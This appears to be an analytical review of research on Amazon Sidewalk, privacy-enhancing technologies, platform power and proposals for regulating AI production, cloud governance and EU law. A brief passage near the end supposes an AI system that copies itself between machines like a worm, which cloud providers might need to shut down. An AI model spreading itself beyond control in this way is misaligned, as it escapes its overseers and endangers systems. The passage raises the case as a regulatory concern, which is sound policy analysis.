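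They had good reasons to accept all this. Sidewalk is free to use and saves them from installing gateways, and AWS helps them update devices remotely and find faults. The researchers coded 48 interview passages as concerning advantages and 42 as concerning disadvantages, though these counts don't measure how much each one mattered. Some companies also wanted to stay on good terms with Amazon because they sold through its shop or hoped to work with its logistics business. "It's like befriending the giant, right?" one interviewee said. Smaller companies found that after investing in Sidewalk they had few engineers left to support other networks, which makes leaving harder.

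### The PET paradox

Van Gend and colleagues divide the paradox into two facets. In the first, a company uses PETs to make a new use of people's devices acceptable. An Echo that served its owner, for example, becomes part of the infrastructure that Amazon offers to other companies, a change they call "flipping" the device. Encryption protects the contents of sensor messages, but the network also creates new information, such as the movements of a tracking tag. If the public debate is only about whether Amazon can read the messages, encryption appears to settle it, and the owner's loss of control over the device gets little attention.

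The evidence for this facet is mostly circumstantial. Amazon first mentioned privacy in connection with Sidewalk after the criticism of 2019, and one interviewee said Amazon was well aware that people might react badly. Another felt that Amazon had used their company "as a pawn" to show that the network was valuable. This does not establish that the encryption calmed the public. Amazon could already update the devices remotely and might have gone ahead anyway.

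The second facet concerns the manufacturers, and the evidence for it is stronger because it comes from people who had to do the work. Amazon gains influence over manufacturers' hardware, software and factories by deciding how they implement privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which is infrastructural power in Gürses's sense. Van Gend and colleagues also credit Amazon with raising security standards in an industry with a weak record. Regardless of what Amazon gains, customers benefit from better keys and longer support.

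It is less clear how much of this power comes from PETs. The factory procedure and the choice of processors follow from the encryption scheme, but Amazon could have required manufacturers to use AWS even on a network without encryption. Van Gend and colleagues treat this requirement as part of the same design because Amazon's cloud handles authentication and decryption.

### Device finding and advertising

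Apple did something similar with Find My, a network in which its products report the location of nearby tags to the tags' owners. Apple enrolled hundreds of millions of devices through an opt-out update. Chipolo, a tracker company that relies on people installing its app, has five million devices. Other companies can make tags for Find My if Apple certifies them, but a tag may not use Apple's network and the manufacturer's own at the same time. An unofficially published specification gives security and privacy as the reason. Competition authorities in several countries have investigated these conditions.

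Apple's App Tracking Transparency, introduced in 2021, requires apps to ask permission before they track users across other companies' apps. Estimates of how many people agree range from 11 to 50 per cent. Apple exempts its tracking across its own apps, which it regards as use of its own customers' data. It also gives buyers of Apple ads faster and more detailed reports than other advertising networks can. In an earlier version of the paper, van Gend and colleagues add that Apple's own prompt encourages people to accept personalised ads, while the prompt it imposes on other apps encourages them to refuse. Apple's share of the advertising market tripled after the change. In 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million, and the Italian authority fined it more than €98 million.

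Google's Privacy Sandbox had a different outcome. In 2020 Google proposed replacing third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people between websites, with new tools inside its Chrome browser. Competition authorities, including Britain's, objected that Google, which both makes the browser and sells advertising, could favour itself. Google switched to a plan based on user consent in 2024 and abandoned most of the new tools in late 2025. The authorities had prevented a possible abuse, but Chrome still allowed third-party cookies.

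Van Gend and colleagues accept that companies whose revenue depends on surveillance will lose money when privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) work. Meta's loss of advertising revenue after Apple's change therefore does not prove wrongdoing by Apple, and Apple's lighter rules for itself are better evidence. In a February 2026 talk to competition specialists, they also asked whether a PET solves an existing problem, as Privacy Sandbox was meant to, or one that a new service creates, as in Sidewalk. The distinction is useful to regulators because blocking a PET in advertising can leave people exposed to tracking that already happens, whereas Sidewalk's encryption protects data that would not exist without Sidewalk.

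### Thread, Helium and Nebula

The researchers compare Sidewalk with three alternatives to show that Amazon's design was not inevitable. Thread is an open standard for linking low-power devices in a mesh. It works with many common chips and lets manufacturers choose their cloud. Helium, like Sidewalk, has a long-range network, but it pays gateway owners in cryptocurrency, and the gateways themselves handle routing and prevent abuse. Nebula, a research design, pays smartphone owners to carry sensor data and keeps its central operator from learning whose phone carried which data.

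These examples show that a network can connect cheap devices without requiring one company's cloud and factory procedures. They are weaker evidence that another network could have done everything Sidewalk does. Thread is mainly useful around a home and could not track a parcel across the country. Nebula carries data only from sensors to manufacturers, and sending commands or updates to devices is harder to make secure and reliable. Helium comes closest, but it has to recruit each gateway owner, whereas Amazon enrolled millions of people by default. If Sidewalk had been opt-in, it would probably have been smaller, at least at first, and so less attractive to manufacturers.

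### Advice to privacy engineers

Gürses presented the Sidewalk study in March 2025 at Dagstuhl Seminar 25112, where computer scientists, lawyers, regulators and people from industry discussed privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) and AI. De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues report in *PETs and AI* that the meeting was about "privacy washing", the use of PETs to make a system look harmless when it still threatens people's privacy. One example was Apple's withdrawn plan to scan photos on people's phones as they uploaded them to iCloud. The organisers criticised existing research for ignoring the power of those who control computing infrastructure.

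The seminar also covered privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) in machine learning, such as training a model on encrypted data or adding random noise so that the model's outputs reveal less about any one person. Rui-Jie Yew of Brown University argued that such techniques have helped developers extract more data and new kinds of data under the cover of legal compliance. Yew's argument resembles the one about Sidewalk, but the Sidewalk interviews are not evidence for it.

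Van Gend and colleagues recommend that engineers start from a system's purpose and restrict any data flow the purpose does not require, whether or not the data are personal. Engineers already draw up threat models, which list what an attacker might be able to do. A conventional threat model for Sidewalk would cover whether Amazon can read a message. The researchers want it also to cover Amazon's ability to change what the gateway does, shut out a manufacturer or profit from resources that the device's owner pays for. Many privacy-enhancing technologies rely on the user's device being trustworthy, but a company that can install protections remotely can also remove them.

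They also call for devices that give users more control, and cite a smartphone design that would stop Apple and Google from restricting what apps do. They want the law to stop manufacturers from using devices they have already sold to provide services to others for the manufacturers' own benefit. Depending on its wording, such a rule could have prevented the 2021 update or required Amazon to ask each owner first.

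## The case for regulating how AI is produced instead of regulating models

The rule that van Gend and colleagues want for devices such as the Echo would apply whether or not a device contains AI. Balayn and Gürses have argued since 2021 that AI policy should work similarly. They want lawmakers to regulate how companies produce and change digital services instead of concentrating on the models inside them. They first made this case in a report for European Digital Rights, an association of civil rights groups, a few months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

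### What debiasing leaves out

EU policy documents of the time treated discrimination by AI largely as a problem of biased data that developers could correct. To *debias* a model, a developer chooses a measure of fairness and adjusts the training data, the training objective or the model's outputs until the model scores well enough on it. Balayn and Gürses (2021), in *Beyond Debiasing*, count more than 20 such measures. A model generally cannot satisfy several of them at once.

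A bank that uses a model to decide on loans may refuse people who would have repaid, or approve people who will not. Making one kind of error equally common in two groups may leave the other kind unequal, and the bank and its applicants have different interests in which error gets priority. If the law only requires debiasing, the provider makes this choice, and so decides what counts as discrimination. Balayn and Gürses cite research on companies that claimed their hiring software was unbiased. Some had treated gender as binary and had not looked at social class or disability.

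A model can also pass every fairness test while doing something objectionable, such as offering subprime loans to all groups at the same rate. It can harm people it makes no predictions about. For example, the navigation app Waze sends drivers off congested highways and through suburban streets, exposing residents to noise and danger.

These objections to debiasing don't rule out regulating models in a better way, but Balayn and Gürses want to regulate how AI is produced instead, because they think lawmakers mistake AI for a finished product. This criticism became the main argument of *Misguided* three years later. *Misguided* points out that postal websites had long failed elderly people and people with accessibility needs, but lawmakers took little interest until the websites acquired AI chatbots. Legislators also added articles on general-purpose AI to the AI Act at the last moment, which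 makes Balayn and Gürses doubt that the law will suit the next technique. *Beyond Debiasing* makes a similar complaint about critics of AI. In a footnote on Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*, it argues that a critique that reduces everything to AI would lose its force if the industry changed its slogan, as it had already done with big data and the internet of things.

### Why a fix may not last

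The road and electricity billing system that Kostova and colleagues describe most clearly illustrates the claim that fixes fail when suppliers keep changing their services. The developers could hide the number of clients by adding meaningless queries to those the system sends to outside services. They would work out how many to add from the speed of those services. If one supplier then moves to a cheaper cloud plan and answers more slowly, the billing company must either handle fewer requests or weaken its clients' privacy by sending fewer meaningless queries, even though the supplier's interface and specification haven't changed.

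Kostova and colleagues also reviewed 118 privacy papers from three leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019 to see how often researchers plan for such changes. Only 13 papers considered that the environment of a design might change. Of the 40 that proposed a component for use in larger systems, three did. The review shows that researchers rarely study privacy protections under changing conditions, but it did not cover how often protections fail in deployed systems. Even so, Kostova and colleagues asked whether software production would have to change before engineers could build in privacy, which anticipates the later argument about AI.

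Bias corrections have the same weakness. A deployer may test a model shortly before the provider retrains it, or use it on people who differ from those in the training data. Balayn and Gürses ask how often auditors would have to repeat their work and what that would cost, but they have no answer. *Misguided* adds that all the suppliers in a chain would have to coordinate their corrections.

Continuous updating can also make services fairer, because a provider that discovers an unfair error can correct it for every customer in one release, which a seller of boxed software could not do. Whether agile production makes services less fair overall is therefore an empirical question, and neither text provides data on it.

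### Who bears the risk

When many companies contribute to a service, it is hard to say who should answer for a failure. Balayn and Gürses call this the many-hands problem and argue that the burden then tends to fall on whoever has the least power to refuse it.

A company that buys a customer service chatbot saves money each time the chatbot keeps someone from phoning the call centre. Customers whose problems the chatbot can't handle spend their own time on them, and disabled customers may have to spend more time. Some of the call centre's work may pass to people who train the chatbot from home, on computers they paid for, with less legal protection than the call centre's employees had. *Beyond Debiasing* cites a survey of 3,500 such online workers in 75 countries as evidence that their work is badly paid and poorly regulated. The company saves on wages but comes to depend on the chatbot's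 supplier.

The evidence of harm to workers is stronger than the evidence of harm to deployers. Neither text estimates how much deployers lose when their suppliers cause failures, or compares that loss with what they save. Although Balayn and Gürses see deployers partly as victims, they want a deployer to answer for discriminatory results even if it bought the system from someone else.

### Why strict rules may suit the largest companies

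If fairness requires coordinating a whole chain of suppliers, a company that owns much of the chain has an advantage. *Misguided* names Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet as the companies probably best placed to meet demands for trustworthy AI. A smaller organisation would more likely rent a model whose general guarantee of fairness was based on a population unlike its own. Balayn and Gürses fear a repeat of what happened with privacy, where large companies used protective techniques to entrench their position. The later Sidewalk interviews support the comparison, because Amazon's security rules gave it influence over other firms' products.

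That evidence concerns privacy, though, and Balayn and Gürses say only that demands for trustworthy AI "may" have this effect. The same objection applies to their own proposals, because a company with its own cloud, models and devices could document its supply chain for an auditor much more easily than a start-up that rents each part. Without exemptions or public help for small providers, regulating production could also favour the largest ones.

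### How they would regulate production

Balayn and Gürses attribute several harms to AI models themselves, including invented facts, leaks of private information from training data, copyright infringement and unfair treatment, such as when a chatbot fails to understand unusual accents. But they dispute that developers can measure and manage these harms in a model while the service around it keeps changing.

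*Misguided* ends with a call to regulate agile production environments but proposes no particular rule, authority or penalty. *Beyond Debiasing* is the earlier text and the more specific one. It recommends that:

- Auditors follow a service along its supply chain and over time, instead of testing it once.
- Providers and deployers check a rented model in each setting where someone uses it. Hundreds of government agencies use Amazon's image recognition service Rekognition, and a test of the service alone would miss what goes wrong in a particular agency.
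- Deployers and affected people can trigger an independent audit, and authorities can restrict or ban a service that fails.
- Deployers can demand a model suited to their own public and seek redress from their suppliers.
- Regulators take account of working conditions and environmental damage in the production of AI.

With these rights, a post office could demand an audit when its chatbot began to fail some groups of customers, and could claim compensation from Salesforce, but only after the damage was done. A duty to announce changes in advance, or to keep the old version available for some months, would deal more directly with unexpected updates, but the recommendations include neither. Keeping old versions available would also leave their security faults in use and require providers to maintain several versions at once.

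Auditing a whole supply chain is also difficult in practice. *Beyond Debiasing* acknowledges that current auditing methods cannot do this and calls for governments to fund the research. Legislators who accepted the argument in 2021 would still have had to work out how to write the law.

### Captured AI and the cloud as regulator

*Misguided* contrasts its position with the view that AI is "captured by a few cloud companies", which it ascribes to Jennifer Cobbe and to Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West. Balayn and Gürses reply that AI is a *product* of the environments those companies built. The difference affects the remedy. More competition or publicly owned computing power could free AI if a few companies had captured it. But if the way software is produced is at fault, the post office would be little better off with ten competing clouds, because they could still rent out services that change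 without warning.

In *Platform power in AI*, Luitse (2024) traced the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google from January 2017 to April 2021 through archived product pages, company blogs and press releases, and identified three sources of their infrastructural power. The companies combine processors, development tools and finished AI services in one system. They encourage others to build on that system, which takes the companies into new sectors such as health care. They also offer complicated processes as ready-made services that hide the technical detail.

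Luitse warns that this material is self-serving and gives no insight into contracts. It is good evidence of what the companies offered but much weaker evidence of whether customers could leave. Luitse's position is closer to Balayn and Gürses's than the word "captured" suggests. Balayn and Gürses cite the study in support of their own account, and Luitse, like them, regards today's large models as the result of earlier industry strategies.

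*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) presents the same concentration as an opportunity for regulation. Training the most advanced models takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised processors, and few companies own these. The paper proposes that governments have those companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what these customers do, and refuse service to those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar to combat money laundering.

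A cloud company can use its billing and hardware data to estimate how much computing a customer has used, and can probably tell whether the customer was training a model or running one. But without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The proposal's case study was a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

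Balayn and Gürses do not discuss this scheme in either text, but their premises suggest an objection. The scheme would give cloud companies a legal reason to inspect and cut off customers that depend on them, some of which are also their competitors. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concerns but expect the effect to be limited, because the scheme covers only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They also want the rules to apply to the cloud companies' own AI projects.

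The size limit answers part of the objection, since it exempts the post office and probably most firms that sell services to it. The power to cut off a rival remains a concern, though a public authority could reduce that concern by deciding itself who is cut off. The scheme would also not help a post office with a faulty chatbot. Heim and colleagues want governments to be able to find and stop dangerous AI development, which is a different problem from the dependence of ordinary deployers.

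### What EU law now covers

The AI Act of 2024 moved partway towards the position of Balayn and Gürses. In *Misguided* they call it promising that the Act distributes responsibilities along what the law calls value chains, but they doubt that its provisions on monitoring, standards and supervised testing take account of continuous updates. Their objection that the Act exempts police and migration authorities is overstated, because it exempts national security but relaxes only some duties for those authorities.

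For high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, the Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A chatbot for lost parcels would probably not count as high-risk. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them.

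The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. A provider such as OpenAI must keep documentation up to date and share it with companies that build on its model, such as Salesforce. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report incidents. The rules don't give the post office a right to refuse an update or keep the previous version. Balayn and Gürses consider this kind of model-focused governance insufficient.

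The European Commission is separately examining the clouds themselves under the Digital Markets Act, which puts special obligations on "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. In November 2025 it began to investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are gatekeepers and whether the law suits cloud services, according to its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both clouds should be gatekeepers, although they don't meet the law's numerical thresholds, as its *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026) reports. Its reasons include lock-in and the high cost of switching, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission considers classifying AWS and Azure as gatekeepers* (2026).

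This inquiry is closer to what Balayn and Gürses want than the model rules are, because it concerns the production environment, whichever technique is popular. But it mainly addresses the difficulty of leaving a supplier, and a customer who leaves may find that the next one also changes its service at will. Marciniak's (2026) research review, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, likewise concludes that competition law is necessary but not enough. Marciniak would add public technical expertise and remedies that work even for people who depend on a dominant provider.

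### Risks that follow the model

*Misguided* claims that little is specific to AI. That claim fits a postal chatbot better than the most capable models. Heim and colleagues are concerned with models that may have dangerous capabilities. They want cloud companies to be able to shut down, for example, an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, copying itself from machine to machine.

Suppose a company delivered two models through the same cloud and under the same contracts, but only the newer one could carry out a cyberattack by itself. The added risk would come from the model rather than the production environment, and a regulator would have to test the model to find it.

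Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also complicate the argument. Companies such as China's Moonshot publish them. A deployer that downloads such a model can keep the same version for years, and the developer can't alter or withdraw it, which removes one source of unexpected changes. But the deployer still needs computing power, which it may rent from one of the same clouds, and Marciniak notes that a choice of many models can hide a common dependence on one cloud or chip supplier.

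The developer of an open-weight model also has fewer chances to prevent misuse, because it cannot supervise copies on other people's machines. A rule about how providers update their services would not cover those copies either. The best time to find a dangerous ability is therefore before the developer publishes the weights.

Judging from their premises, Balayn and Gürses could reply that they were asking how companies make and deliver AI services, which need not change when a model becomes more capable. They could add that companies decide when to release a model, who gets access, which safeguards stay on and how closely to monitor customers. These are all decisions about production, and testing one version of a model provides little evidence about the next.

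I think this reply is right about how a dangerous ability reaches the public, but it assumes that somebody has already measured the ability. A regulator that examined only a company's contracts and update practices could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. This counts against replacing rules on models with rules on production, though not against having both. *Misguided* presents the choice as a replacement when it asks for regulation of production "rather than the latest technology trends".

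*Misguided* does not mention catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The recommendations in *Beyond Debiasing* do not address them either, though they cover large-scale harms such as election manipulation. Neither text shows whether Gürses thinks advanced AI could escape human control.
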